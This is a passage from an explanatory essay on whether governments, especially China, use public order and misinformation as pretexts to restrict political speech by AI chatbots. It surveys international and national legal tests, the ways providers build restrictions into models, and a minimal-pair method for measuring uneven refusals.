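# Public order and misinformation as pretexts for suppressing political speech in AI

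## Why governments restrict what AI says about politics, and what a pretext is

Governments in several countries limit what artificial intelligence systems may say about politics. The limits apply mostly to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, which write an answer to whatever a user types. Officials usually say that the restricted speech would cause disorder, or that it is false and does harm. They rarely defend the limits as protection from criticism. Sometimes the stated reason is the real one, but it can also be a pretext that hides the suppression of dissent, and it is often hard to tell which from the wording of the rule.

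A rule against rumours that threaten social stability can be used to remove true statements as well as false ones. In November 2026, China's Ministry of Public Security publicised the case of an internet user surnamed Ma, who had used AI tools to make a video of the glass-bottomed bridge at Zhangjiajie Grand Canyon breaking apart while people fled. *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, says the video of this invented collapse caused panic and "disrupted public order". Few people anywhere would object to taking it down. But the same wording could also cover a true account of June 1989, when the Chinese army killed protesters in and around Tiananmen Square, if an official or a nervous company decided to read it that way. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that most Chinese chatbots rejected questions about the massacre,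 in an article that Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes at length.

### The two reasons

The public-order rationale is the claim that speech must be restricted because it would cause disorder or endanger social stability. This concern can be reasonable. *Freedom on the Net 2026* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the annual survey by the American non-profit Freedom House, reports that in December 2025 online rumours accused Bangladesh's two most prominent independent news outlets, Prothom Alo and The Daily Star, of sympathy for India, which in Bangladeshi politics implied support for the ousted prime minister Sheikh Hasina. Mobs attacked and burned both offices, endangering the journalists who worked there. A government that had slowed those posts for one night might have saved the offices, but it would also have been suppressing political speech.

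The misinformation rationale is that speech must be restricted because it is false and the falsehood does harm, since people act on what they believe. Another of the Chinese police cases, reprinted in IT之家's *公安部网安局公布 10 起 AI 造谣典型案例* (2026), involved an invented norovirus outbreak that had supposedly closed schools in four provinces. A parent who believed it might well have kept a healthy child at home. AI strengthens the argument because people can now make convincing footage of a disaster without a film crew. Chatbots add another worry, because a user sees one fluent answer without the competing headlines that a search page would show.

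The misinformation rationale fails if the speech is true, but the public-order rationale can still apply, since an accurate report of a massacre may bring a crowd into the street faster than an invented one. A government that wants to suppress a true report must therefore either call it false or cite public order. Rules that combine the two rationales spare officials that choice. The Chinese police called Ma's video both false and disruptive, and it was false. When a report is true, an official can make the same two claims and rely on the disruption without proving that the report is false.

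### When a stated reason is a pretext

A pretext is a stated reason for a restriction that is not the real reason. Calling a reason a pretext is a claim about the government's motive, which is easy to confuse with a claim about the quality of the restriction. A government can sincerely want to stop misinformation and still write a clumsy rule that bans far too much, or it can use misinformation as a pretext for punishing someone who really did lie.

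One way to tell a sincere restriction from a pretext is to ask whether officials would still impose it if one of their possible motives disappeared. If they would restrict the speech even if it did the government no political damage, because they fear a riot or a false alarm, the restriction is sincere. If they would restrict it even when there was plainly no chance of a riot or a false alarm, the stated reason is a pretext. Officials can also have mixed motives, such as a real fear of disorder and a wish to be rid of a critic. Mixed motives are probably common, since most governments that face unrest would like both less violence and less criticism, and one order can serve both aims.

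Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids states to use the restrictions that the Convention permits for any purpose other than those it prescribes. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 18 of the Convention* (February 2026 edition) explains how judges apply this rule. They ask whether the authorities had an "ulterior purpose", meaning one that the Convention does not prescribe and that usually differs from the one the authorities proclaimed. If the authorities also had a legitimate purpose, the judges ask which of the two was predominant, meaning which one "truly actuated the authorities". A state does not breach Article 18 if its ulterior purpose was secondary, but it does if the legitimate purpose was "simply a cover" for the ulterior one.

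The Court thus treats some restrictions with mixed motives, but not all, as misuses of power, even when an honest concern is partly behind them. At the extreme are cases such as *Kavala v. Turkey* (2019), in which the Court found that Turkey had detained a businessman and human-rights defender solely to silence him.

The Court also requires the legitimate purpose of a continuing restriction to remain its main purpose throughout, so a measure that begins as an honest response to an emergency can become a pretext even if its text doesn't change. The judges look for objective signs of the authorities' purpose, and no longer presume good faith unless the complainant rebuts it. That seems the right approach for AI rules too, since outsiders can't directly observe a ministry's motives. For those rules, the signs that matter most are evidence of harm, the lack of a milder remedy, and equal treatment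 of speech whichever side it helps.

Officials can use a law as a pretext whether or not it was written as one. Vesteinsson gives an example from Mexico, where the state of San Luis Potosí made it a crime to use a person's image or voice in AI-generated material without permission, or to intentionally spread AI-generated disinformation. Freedom House regards impersonation as a real problem that such laws can reasonably address, and this law exempted journalism. Even so, in May 2026 the authorities used it to arrest two online journalists, apparently for covering a video that appeared to show a local gang accusing the governor of corruption. The governor said AI had generated the footage. He may have been right, but he was the person the video accused, and reporting that a video exists is different from making one. The case suggests that the authorities used the law as a pretext, but it doesn't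 show why the legislature passed it.

### Why the wording settles so little

The wording of these rules is part of the problem. "Social stability" describes a condition of society, not a kind of statement, so anything that angers many people at once might disturb it, including an accurate budget figure. A "rumour" in ordinary usage is an unconfirmed report, which may well turn out to be true. The first news of a disaster or a killing is nearly always a rumour in this sense until somebody with authority confirms it. If the report is about the government, that authority may be the government itself. "False information" sounds more definite, but somebody still has to decide what is false.

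*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), China's national safety standard for generative AI, has an appendix of risks that companies must look for in training data and in answers. The list includes "undermining national unity and social stability" and "false and harmful information" along with terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, and the appendix defines none of them. A company could classify the fake bridge under either phrase, and it could classify a true account of 1989 under the stability phrase without deciding whether the account was true.

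The word "safety" can itself cover both protecting people and censoring political speech. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated a related draft standard as *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. A summary in the translation explains that the Chinese notion of safety includes protecting people physically, preventing disinformation, and censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule. Someone who supports a "safety" rule for the first two purposes therefore ends up supporting the third as well. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the misuse of AI safety methods, warn that the same thing could happen gradually if a government extends an existing legal duty to prevent "harmful content", possibly using national security as the pretext.

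Legislators use broad words because they cannot foresee every harmful thing that people will post or a chatbot will write, so vagueness alone does not prove bad faith. Because a vague law leaves the decision to whoever applies it, evidence of bad faith has to come from how they apply it.

### How a legal duty reaches a model

AI plays different roles in these disputes. Ma was a person speaking with the help of AI, and the police acted against Ma, much as they could have over a video faked with ordinary editing software. When a chatbot will not discuss 1989, the restriction is on what the AI itself says, and its users lose something as a result. AI can also be the censor's tool, used to find or suppress what people write elsewhere. *Guided Intelligence*, a study of Chinese AI strategy by Colville, Yang and colleagues, says the official name for this use is "public opinion monitoring", which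 includes harvesting information from the internet. The study traces it to a 2017 State Council document that expected AI to help in "maintaining social stability". The stated reason can thus be word for word the same for a program that scans people's posts and a chatbot that declines a question, although the two restrict very different things.

Restricting a chatbot takes an extra step because the law binds the provider, the company that offers the model to the public, and not the model itself. The provider has to turn a phrase such as "social stability" into technical restrictions on the model. Ball and Hackemann divide the methods for doing this into three layers, according to when the provider intervenes.

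The earliest form of control is training-data filtering. A language model learns from an enormous collection of text, and before training begins the provider can use lists of forbidden words, blocks on whole websites, or classifiers (smaller programs that sort text into categories) to remove documents. If every account of an event is gone, the model cannot describe the event unless a later stage of training or the user supplies the facts. This is the deepest form of control and the most expensive, since changing it means training the model again. A filter meant to stop falsehoods can also produce them. *Punished for a Prompt*, a T-invariant article about AI regulation in Russia, points out that a model may fill gaps in its data with plausible inventions.

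For that reason, T-invariant explains, developers usually train on fuller data and then correct the model's behaviour by fine-tuning, a second and much shorter round of training. The model produces answers, human raters mark them as good or bad, and training makes answers like the good ones more likely. Some companies replace much of the rating with written principles, which are easier to revise. The method works the same way whatever the raters or principles favour, so it can teach a model to decline a question about a president as well as a request for bomb-making instructions. It can also teach the model to give the official account of a war in a calm and helpful tone. Colville and colleagues call this last practice guidance rather than censorship, because the user receives an answer, though a curated one. The effects of fine-tuning persist in the model, although people with access to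 the model can train some of them away, and users can get round them with clever phrasing.

The last layer works while the service is running. Providers can put hidden instructions before every conversation, screen what users type, and add an output filter, which is software outside the model that blocks or replaces an answer after the model has generated it. Such filters are crude and cheap, but a provider can update them much faster than it could retrain a model. This is a great advantage when the list of banned names and organisations changes from week to week, as T-invariant reports it does in Russia.

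Some layers are easier for an outsider to detect than others. An output filter leaves the clearest trace, because the model may already have written the answer. Ball and Hackemann cite Financial Times journalists who watched the Chinese model Yi-large produce a reply critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Fine-tuning can make a model refuse openly or deflect, which means withholding help without saying so, for instance by pointing to official channels. A user may not recognise a deflection as a restriction. Data filtering leaves almost no trace, because the model has no good answer to give and an unintentional gap in the data would look the same.

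Because of this chain, any judgment about motive must consider the provider's motives as well as the government's. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, point to a familiar problem with private intermediaries. If a company faces punishment for letting a forbidden answer through but little or none for blocking a permitted one, it will block too much. Unclear rules make this worse. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model had failed the official review at the first attempt, that "the reason wasn't very clear", and that passing took "a bit of guessing and adjusting". A chatbot's refusal to answer a harmless question about politics therefore doesn't show, by itself, whether the state wanted the refusal or a frightened company guessed wrong.

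### Deleted posts and refused questions

Older forms of censorship leave more evidence than a chatbot's refusal does. When a platform deletes a post, the author notices, and so may everyone who read it. Researchers can save copies of posts as they appear and later count how many have vanished. Only the user who asked sees a refusal, as Liu and colleagues observe. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a chatbot that was asked about the life of Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize and died in detention. The chatbot apologetically declined and added, "Let's change the subject." A user who had never heard of Liu Xiaobo would have learned nothing about him from this reply.

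Refusals also reach further than deletions, which remove what someone has already written. A restriction on a chatbot applies to every future request on the subject that triggers it, and it covers help with tasks as well as the chatbot's own statements. A user may be unable to get a petition drafted or a leaflet translated, so the text that a censor might once have deleted is never produced.

Researchers can ask a chatbot the same question twice, changing only one detail, such as the country it names. If the model answers one version of this "minimal pair" and refuses the other, the detail made the difference. Researchers rarely find such pairs among deleted posts. The method works on any model they can access, including copies running far from the government whose rules shaped it. Liu and colleagues note that a filter on a company's servers affects only that company's service, while a restriction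 trained into the model remains in the copies people download and run.

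## How to test a stated reason: harm, necessity and even enforcement

International law has a procedure for judging a government's reasons for restricting speech, and most of it carries over to AI. It comes from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty. The article protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information of all kinds. Its third paragraph allows a state to restrict this freedom only by law, and only when necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.

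Public order is on that list, so a government can rely on it directly. Falsehood is not on the list, and Khan (2021), as UN special rapporteur on free expression, told the Human Rights Council in *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression* that banning false information is not a legitimate aim in itself. A government that cites misinformation must therefore also show that the falsehood damages something on the list, such as public health or other people's right to vote.

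Russia, Turkey, India and the United States have all joined the treaty. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, so critics of Chinese rules can cite the treaty as an argument but not as binding law.

Experts have since worked out what the conditions mean in practice, partly because governments were abusing them. AAICJ's *Siracusa Principles* came out of a meeting in Siracusa, Italy, to which this American association of jurists invited 31 specialists in international law. The association was worried that states often restricted rights "under the pretext of" an emergency or a threat to national security. The UN Economic and Social Council's published version, *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), bars states from using a restriction for any purpose except the one for which it was prescribed.

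The conditions test whether a restriction is lawful and also provide evidence about motive. Officials who really fear a riot will normally look for signs of one, choose a measure that might prevent it, and act against whoever is stirring it up.

### Evidence of harm

The government bears the burden of proof. *General comment No. 34* (2011), the UN Human Rights Committee's interpretation of Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, requires a state to demonstrate the precise nature of the threat in the individual case and a "direct and immediate connection" between the expression and the threat. The Committee, made up of the experts who monitor the treaty, decides for itself whether the restriction was necessary and doesn't give governments the benefit of the doubt that some courts do.

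A ministry would meet this standard if it could show that a post had given a journalist's address to an angry crowd two streets away, but not if it only asserted that a post might affect social stability. Showing that a post is wrong would not be enough either, because the Committee holds that the treaty does not permit general bans on mistaken opinions or incorrect interpretations of past events.

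Many laws against false news don't require evidence of harm. Khan found that they often define neither the falsehood nor the harm, and quotes a provision from Singapore under which "a statement is false if it is false or misleading". Without a definition of the harm, a court can't check whether the speech threatens to cause it.

The standard is even stricter for national security. Experts convened in 1995 by ARTICLE 19, a free-speech organisation, wrote the *Johannesburg Principles on National Security, Freedom of Expression and Access to Information* (1996), which Media Defence, a group that helps journalists with legal cases, describes as non-binding but frequently cited. Under Principle 6, a government may punish speech as a threat to national security only if it can show that the speaker intended to incite imminent violence, that violence was likely, and that the speech was directly connected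 to it.

Principle 2(b) addresses pretexts by ruling out any restriction whose "genuine purpose or demonstrable effect" is to protect interests unrelated to national security, for example by sparing a government embarrassment, hiding wrongdoing or entrenching an ideology. Including effects makes the rule easier to apply, because an outsider can observe them without knowing officials' motives. But effects are weak evidence of motive. Removing a false story about a minister spares the minister embarrassment even when the official who removed it was thinking only of public safety.

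Lawyers call incitement an inchoate crime because a person can commit it even if the harm never happens, so officials can act before anyone is hurt. OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013) includes the Rabat Plan of Action, in which experts convened by the UN's human rights office proposed a six-part test for criminal incitement. Judges consider the political context, the speaker's standing with the audience, the intent, the content and form of the words, the reach of the speech, and the likelihood of harm. On likelihood, they must find a reasonable probability that the speech would succeed in producing action against the target group. The experts had national, racial and religious hatred in mind, but Khan thinks the factors may sometimes suit disinformation too.

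By these factors, most chatbot answers about politics look fairly harmless. Each reply goes privately to one person who asked for it. A million people may receive much the same reply, but mobs don't usually form when people receive a message separately. Help with a task can be more dangerous. If a user asks for fifty versions of a false report that a named mosque is hiding kidnapped children, all short enough to post, the intended audience is the public, and the provider can foresee that.

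A sincere government can fail this test, since frightened officials often act on thin evidence, and a government that wants to silence a critic can pass it by citing a real threat. Failure is stronger evidence of a pretext when a restriction has lasted for years and nobody in government has tried to find out whether the speech does any harm.

### Necessity

Even a real danger doesn't justify a restriction if a milder one would also have prevented the harm. The UN Economic and Social Council text bars states from using more restrictive means than the purpose requires, and again makes the state prove it. The UN Human Rights Committee illustrates the rule with two Canadian cases. It rejected a ban on commercial advertising in one language, because the authorities could have protected the other language without restricting speech. But it accepted the transfer of a teacher who had published material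 hostile to a religious community. The move to a non-teaching job protected children of that faith without a prosecution.

OHCHR lists the right of correction and the right of reply among the milder remedies for false speech that states should consider before turning to criminal law. Khan accepts that election laws may forbid falsehoods about the integrity of the vote if the bans are narrow and temporary. Internet shutdowns are at the other extreme. Indonesia's government cut off the internet in Papua and West Papua during unrest, saying that it wanted to stop fake news, and a court found the measure excessive and unnecessary. Khan adds that shutdowns probably encourage rumours because they prevent people from checking facts.

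AI makes refusals harder to defend under this test. A newspaper prints its correction a day late, and many readers of the original story never see it, whereas a chatbot can put the correction in the same reply as the claim, with a date and a source. If officials fear that people will believe false things about a protest, a chatbot that refuses to discuss it leaves users with whatever they heard elsewhere. This argument is weaker against the public-order rationale, because officials may fear the accurate answer itself.

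OSCE's *Joint Declaration on Freedom of Expression and “Fake News”, Disinformation and Propaganda*, which free-speech monitors from the UN and three regional organisations adopted in March 2017, treats any content filter as unjustifiable if a government imposes it and users cannot control it. Read literally, that would rule out every output filter that a state requires, including one that blocks instructions for making nerve gas. The monitors wrote the rule years before ChatGPT, and it seems too blunt for AI. It is still a reason to ask who controls a filter and whether an adult user can turn it off.

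A restriction that fails the necessity test is excessive, but it may not be a pretext. A provider may block a whole topic because that is the cheapest way to avoid a fine. The evidence of pretext is stronger if the provider uses a milder method elsewhere. For example, a chatbot might answer a false rumour about vaccines with a correction and a link, but refuse to discuss an equally false rumour about a minister. The company clearly knows how to correct a false rumour, so its failure to do so for the minister needs an explanation.

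### Even enforcement

A government concerned about falsehood should apply the same standard whichever side the falsehood helps. Principle 4 of the ARTICLE 19 text forbids restrictions that discriminate by political opinion, and the other standards contain similar rules, but governments may not follow them in practice. The experts in Rabat were concerned that authorities failed to prosecute real incitement while using vague incitement laws to persecute minorities, a pattern that OHCHR says "seems to be pervasive".

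The comparison should include officials' own statements. Under the OSCE declaration, state actors should not spread claims that they know, or reasonably should know, to be false. Khan gives an example from Myanmar, where a unit called the "Tatmadaw true news information team", named after the country's armed forces, posted doctored and mislabelled photographs about the crisis over the Rohingya minority. Facebook blocked its accounts in 2018. If a government runs a team like this while it prosecutes people for rumours, the prosecutions are unlikely to be motivated by a dislike of falsehood.

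The state is formally required to justify unequal treatment, but in practice outsiders have to find it first, because ministries don't publish lists of the falsehoods they left alone. The search is worthwhile because uneven enforcement is more direct evidence of motive than a failure to show harm or necessity. Carelessness or panic can explain why officials remove too much, but it is harder to see how either would lead them to remove mostly what hurts their own side.

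A government can still suppress dissent with a rule it enforces evenly. It could forbid chatbots to discuss the president, whether the user wants praise or criticism. It could also block every call to gather, including those by its own supporters. The second rule targets collective-action potential, which is how much speech helps people organise, and it does little harm to a ruling party that already controls the police and the television stations.

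### How European judges look for a hidden purpose

Courts have usually preferred not to ask about motive. The European Court of Human Rights admits that governments can persuade it relatively easily that a restriction had a legitimate aim, even when the complainant argues well that the real aim was different. It tends to accept the stated aim quickly and focus on whether the restriction was necessary.

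Article 18 of the European Convention covers cases where that isn't enough. According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide, its drafters wanted to guard against states that suppress a freedom through minor measures taken "with the pretext of" organising its exercise. For decades the article had little effect. The legal scholar Başak Çalı explained on Verfassungsblog (2017) that applicants in practice needed direct proof of bad faith, such as a written agreement, which governments rarely leave behind.

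The Court changed its approach in *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017) by introducing the predominant-purpose test, which the legal blog Strasbourg Observers (2017) called entirely new. The authorities had arrested Vano Merabishvili, a former prime minister, in 2013, after his party lost power. His lawyers alleged two hidden purposes, and the Court treated them very differently.

One allegation was that the government wanted Merabishvili out of politics. The European Court of Human Rights found the suspicion understandable, given the timing and the prosecution of several other former ministers, but it was not persuaded. Those prosecutions could equally reflect a wish to deal with wrongdoing that nobody could have prosecuted while his party was in power. The judges also compared how Georgian courts had treated similar people, and this evidence of even enforcement favoured the government. By September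 2013, 35 former high officials faced charges, of whom 14 were in pre-trial detention and 14 others were on bail. The court that detained Merabishvili had released a co-accused, another prominent member of his party.

Merabishvili won on his other allegation, that prosecutors were using the detention to extract information. Civil.ge's *ECHR Grand Chamber Ruling into Merabishvili’s Pretrial Detention Case* reports that the detention was justified at the start, but that its predominant purpose later became obtaining information on unrelated matters, including a case against the former president, Mikheil Saakashvili.

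The judgment also settled how to prove a pretext. The European Court of Human Rights formally requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but this can consist of several strong inferences that point the same way. If only the government has the relevant information and withholds it without a good explanation, the judges may draw conclusions from that. They may also use reports by journalists and non-governmental organisations to corroborate other facts. Most evidence about AI restrictions is similarly circumstantial.

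In *Case of Merabishvili v. Georgia*, eight judges, including Raimondi and Spano, wanted a narrower rule that would apply Article 18 only in "the most serious of cases". They point out that the Court weighs how reprehensible the hidden purpose was. Weighing this makes sense for a court deciding which violations to condemn most severely, but it is less helpful for diagnosing a pretext, because how bad a motive is doesn't show how much it influenced anyone.

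Finding a hidden purpose doesn't guarantee a remedy either. In August 2026 the European Court of Human Rights gave judgment in a second case brought by Osman Kavala, who had won the 2019 case against Turkey. The case concerned his conviction and continued detention, which the Court's *Article 18* (2026) page describes as contrary to two earlier judgments.

### American doctrine on pretexts

In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about a man who burned his draft card, the US Supreme Court said it would not strike down an otherwise constitutional law merely because legislators allegedly had an illicit motive. Elena Kagan, then a law professor and now a Supreme Court justice, argued in *Private Speech, Public Purpose* (1996) that free-speech doctrine nonetheless serves to detect such motives. Because judges can seldom prove a motive directly, she argued, they developed rules that identify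 the laws most likely to have been passed for illicit reasons.

Suppose a city bans posters criticising the mayor and says that it wants to reduce litter, but still allows concert posters, which make just as much litter. Either the city doesn't care much about litter or it cares about something else as well. Lawyers call such a law underinclusive, because it misses much of the harm that supposedly prompted it. A law can also be overinclusive, meaning that it restricts speech that doesn't cause the harm. On Kagan's account, judges are testing whether the stated aim is real when they demand a close fit between it and the restriction.

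Kagan's argument explains why necessity and even-handed enforcement can be evidence of motive as well as conditions of fairness. It also implies that these tests will sometimes misjudge motive, since they will make an honest legislator who drafts badly look guilty and may miss a censor who has good lawyers.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a case unrelated to speech, the Supreme Court took the rarer step of rejecting an official's explanation outright. Wilbur Ross, the secretary of commerce, had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, and said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal records showed that Ross had wanted the question from early on. Commerce officials had then looked for another department to request it, and had tried the Department of Homeland Security before the Justice Department agreed. Chief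 Justice John Roberts, joined on this point by Kagan and three others, concluded that the stated reason was contrived.

The Court had also held that asking about citizenship was within the range of reasonable choices. A decision can therefore be defensible on its merits even when the reason given for it is false. Roberts wrote that officials may have unstated reasons alongside their stated one, but that here the stated one explained too little. The evidence was largely about dates, which investigators can also check in AI policy. If a ministry drafted its chatbot rule a year before the riot that supposedly made it necessary, the riot was not the original reason.

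Justice Clarence Thomas warned in dissent that a suspicious judge could connect scattered facts into a conspiracy in almost any case. This is a real danger, and probably a greater one for people who study censorship for a living. One safeguard is to decide what to compare, and what result would count in the government's favour, before collecting the data.

### Turning the tests into measurements

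Minimal pairs make that kind of advance planning possible for chatbots. A researcher writes many pairs, submits each request several times because answers vary, and counts how often the model helps with one version but not the other. People who don't know the study's purpose should sort the answers, since a polite deflection is easy to mistake for help.

The choice of detail matters more than the number of pairs. This table shows the different patterns to expect from a fear of falsehood, a fear of disorder and a wish to suppress criticism.

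| Detail changed | Fear of falsehood | Fear of disorder | Suppression of criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true claim becomes false | More restriction | No change, if both are equally inflammatory | No change |
| A falsehood against the government becomes an equally inflammatory one in its favour | No change | No change | Less restriction |
| An opinion becomes a call to gather | No change | More restriction | Often more restriction |
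| The home government becomes a foreign one | No change | Less restriction | Less restriction |

Changing the country in a request is easy, but the table shows the limitation of this test. A government has good reason to care more about riots at home than abroad, so a model that criticises foreign leaders but not its own country's is consistent with both a fear of disorder and the suppression of criticism. This result counts mainly against the misinformation rationale. To separate the other two explanations, a researcher needs stories that are equally likely to cause disorder. One request could ask for a false report that police beat a student to death, and another for a false report that protesters beat a police officer to death. A model that refuses both, or writes both, treats the two sides alike. If it writes only the report that blames the protesters, fear of disorder is a poor explanation.

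Even a well-made pair of requests has confounding factors. A model may have been trained on much more text about one country than another, and the name of a country at war may trigger a rule about violence. Testing several countries and adding harmless requests about each, such as a question about its railways, helps show how much of the difference comes from politics.

A consistent difference could come from officials, a nervous company or an accident of the training data. To find out which, researchers can compare versions of a model from before and after a new rule, and companies that are subject to the rule with companies that are not.

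Researchers can also measure necessity. They can rank each response by how restrictive it is, rather than recording only whether the model refused. The scale runs from a full answer to an answer with a warning or correction, a deflection, a refusal, and finally deletion by an output filter. Researchers can then check whether earlier versions used corrections and whether anyone found that the corrections had failed. A company that went straight to refusals on political subjects never learned whether a warning or correction would have been enough.

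### A worked example

Suppose researchers collect 200 false political stories from a country's social media. Half damage the government and half help it, and the two groups have equal reach. Officials remove 60 of the 100 hostile stories and 6 of the 100 favourable ones, so a hostile story is ten times as likely to be removed.

Luck cannot plausibly explain this. If officials had picked 66 of the 200 stories without considering which side each story helped, they would have taken about 33 from each group, give or take three or four. They actually took 60 from one group, which is about eight standard deviations above 33.

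We can also use these numbers to estimate roughly what officials would do without a political motive. If the two groups are alike in every other respect, 6 per cent is the rate at which officials remove a falsehood that does the government no damage. At that rate, they would have removed about 6 of the hostile stories. The other 54 removals, nine-tenths of the total, depended on which side the story favoured.

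How much the tenfold ratio should change a reader's mind depends on how much more often such a gap appears when the stated reason is a pretext than when it is sincere. Suppose a reader starts with a 1 in 4 chance of a pretext, or odds of 1 to 3. Suppose also that 60 per cent of pretextual campaigns would produce a gap this large, and that 10 per cent of sincere ones would, for some innocent reason. The gap is then six times as likely under a pretext, so the reader multiplies the odds by six, rather than ten, and gets 2 to 1, or a probability of about 67 per cent.

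The 60 and 10 per cent figures are guesses, and the 10 matters most. If researchers rule out innocent explanations so thoroughly that only 2 per cent of sincere campaigns would still show the gap, the gap becomes thirty times as likely under a pretext as under a sincere campaign, and the reader should be about 91 per cent confident of a pretext. A more trusting reader, who initially put the chance of a pretext at 1 in 10, would reach 40 per cent using the original figures and 77 per cent using the 2 per cent figure. Two reasonable people can therefore draw different levels of confidence from the same evidence, although both should become more suspicious.

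Officials may have removed more hostile stories because more of them were dangerous, and this innocent explanation is the first to check. If 80 hostile stories and 8 favourable ones threatened to set off violence, and officials removed three-quarters of each group and no harmless stories, they would have removed 60 hostile stories and 6 favourable ones while enforcing the rule evenly. But if each side had 50 dangerous stories, the same totals would mean that officials removed at least 10 harmless stories that hurt the government and left up at least 44 dangerous ones that helped it. Because the totals don't distinguish these cases, researchers have to rate the danger of every story before they know which ones officials removed.

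Another possible explanation is that officials act only on reports from the public, and opponents of the government complain less. But if most reports come from ministries, this explains how the bias operates without excusing it. The hostile stories could also have been easier to disprove, or could have come from a network of fake accounts that a platform would have removed whatever they posted. Some may have been deleted by the people who posted them. Finally, the sample may be skewed. Researchers who take their falsehoods from a government fact-checking site will find many hostile stories that officials had already noticed, and few favourable ones.

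### Objections to the tests

Some governments would say that the tests assume liberal values, because they treat free speech as the norm and make the state justify every exception. The treaty does work this way. The experts at Siracusa acknowledged that there is "no single model of a democratic society", and they defined public order broadly, as the rules that keep a society functioning or the fundamental principles on which it rests. A one-party state could argue that the party's leadership is such a principle. But the experts' text, a UN Economic and Social Council document, also includes respect for human rights in public order, and the UN Human Rights Committee holds that punishing the media solely for criticising the government can never be necessary.

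People who disagree about values, including free speech, can still detect a pretext by checking whether a government applies its stated reason consistently. If officials say that falsehood is the problem, anyone can ask what they did about falsehoods that favoured them. If officials instead say openly that criticism of the party is the disorder they want to prevent, they are no longer using a pretext, and the argument is about whether that aim is acceptable.

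Motives are also mixed, and a government isn't one person. A minister may want to stop a riot, a censor may want a promotion, and the company that runs the chatbot may want to keep its licence. A simple verdict of "sincere" or "pretext" is therefore misleading in many cases. Measuring how many removals the stated reason could explain is more informative. In the worked example, a real concern about falsehood could explain 6 of the 60 removals, and something else the other 54.

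A stated reason is harder to test when the evidence for it is secret. A government may have intelligence that a foreign service planted the hostile stories, and publishing it could expose an informant. For cases where a state refuses to release information, Principle 14 of the ARTICLE 19 text provides for an independent reviewer with the right to see what is being withheld. The same kind of review could work when a government has a secret reason for restricting a chatbot. Without an independent reviewer, outsiders can't tell real intelligence from an invention, so it seems fair to give such claims little weight. A government that could show the evidence to a judge but chooses not to has less excuse than one that keeps it from the press to protect a source.

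The strongest objection is that prevention can't wait for proof. Rumours spread in hours and have led to killings, so an official who waits for a study may act too late. The standards already allow for some of this, since the Rabat test requires a reasonable probability of harm rather than an actual victim. But even in a national emergency, the UN Economic and Social Council principles require an actual or imminent danger, not just fear of a potential one. They also require states to end emergency measures as soon as the emergency allows, and legislatures to review the need for them promptly and periodically.

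For social media posts, this leads to a workable compromise in which officials act quickly on weak evidence for a few days, then have to justify themselves or stop. The compromise suits chatbot restrictions less well because, although a provider can remove an output filter once the rumour has passed, a refusal trained into a model outlasts the emergency. A government that requires such training for a whole subject can't justify it by how fast a rumour spreads.

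## China's rules for chatbots and the safety standard behind them

### Why officials treat speech as a security risk

Chinese regulators had a legal category for politically risky online services four years before ChatGPT was released. In November 2018 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, issued rules for services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity". Their stated purpose, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), is to safeguard national security, social order and the public interest. The category includes forums, chat groups, short videos, live streams and any other service that gives people a channel for their opinions or could "incite the public to engage in specific activities".

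The reasoning is that a popular service can carry one message to millions of people before the authorities notice, so the company must have its safeguards ready before it launches. Under the 2018 rules, it reviews how it verifies users' identities, what records it keeps of their activity, and how it would control harmful information and "the risk of losing control over social mobilization". It then sends a report to the local internet regulator and the police. It must repeat the review and report if its audience grows sharply or if harmful information has spread on the service. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, read the rules as a way to neutralise shocks from new technologies in advance.

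Other governments also worry about crowds that form online, and the mobs that burned two newspaper offices in Bangladesh show why. But the 2018 rules cover more than violence, since a peaceful petition drive is also social mobilisation and the authorities could lose control of it without anybody getting hurt. The Star's *Chinese regulator orders detailed user data to fight online mobilisation* (2018) described the policy as a crackdown on dissenting opinion and online social movements. That was a journalist's description, and the rules never mention dissent. The foreword to the DigiChina translation notes that the rules placed no new limits on what individuals could post.

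The next rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), cover "deep synthesis", or AI-generated media, including deepfakes, and took effect in January 2023. The aims listed in their opening article are to promote core socialist values, protect national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organisations. A year and a half later, a committee under the same regulator published a non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. Its table of risks, reproduced in DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), lists "confusing facts, misleading users and bypassing authentication" as a single risk. This grouping helps explain why officials regard deepfakes as a security matter, since a fake face that fools viewers might also fool a bank's identity check.

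The second version of the framework, from September 2025, lists disinformation among the risks to society, alongside crime and weaponisation, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025). It also takes a very broad view of order, warning in a passage quoted by China Daily that AI is upending conventional views on employment, childbirth and education, "thus challenging the traditional social order". By that reasoning, a change in people's views on having children could be treated as part of a security problem.

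In the Carnegie Endowment analysis *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) count nearly thirty risks in the second version, including chemical and nuclear weapons and loss of human control over AI. But they judge that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

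### The 2023 Interim Measures

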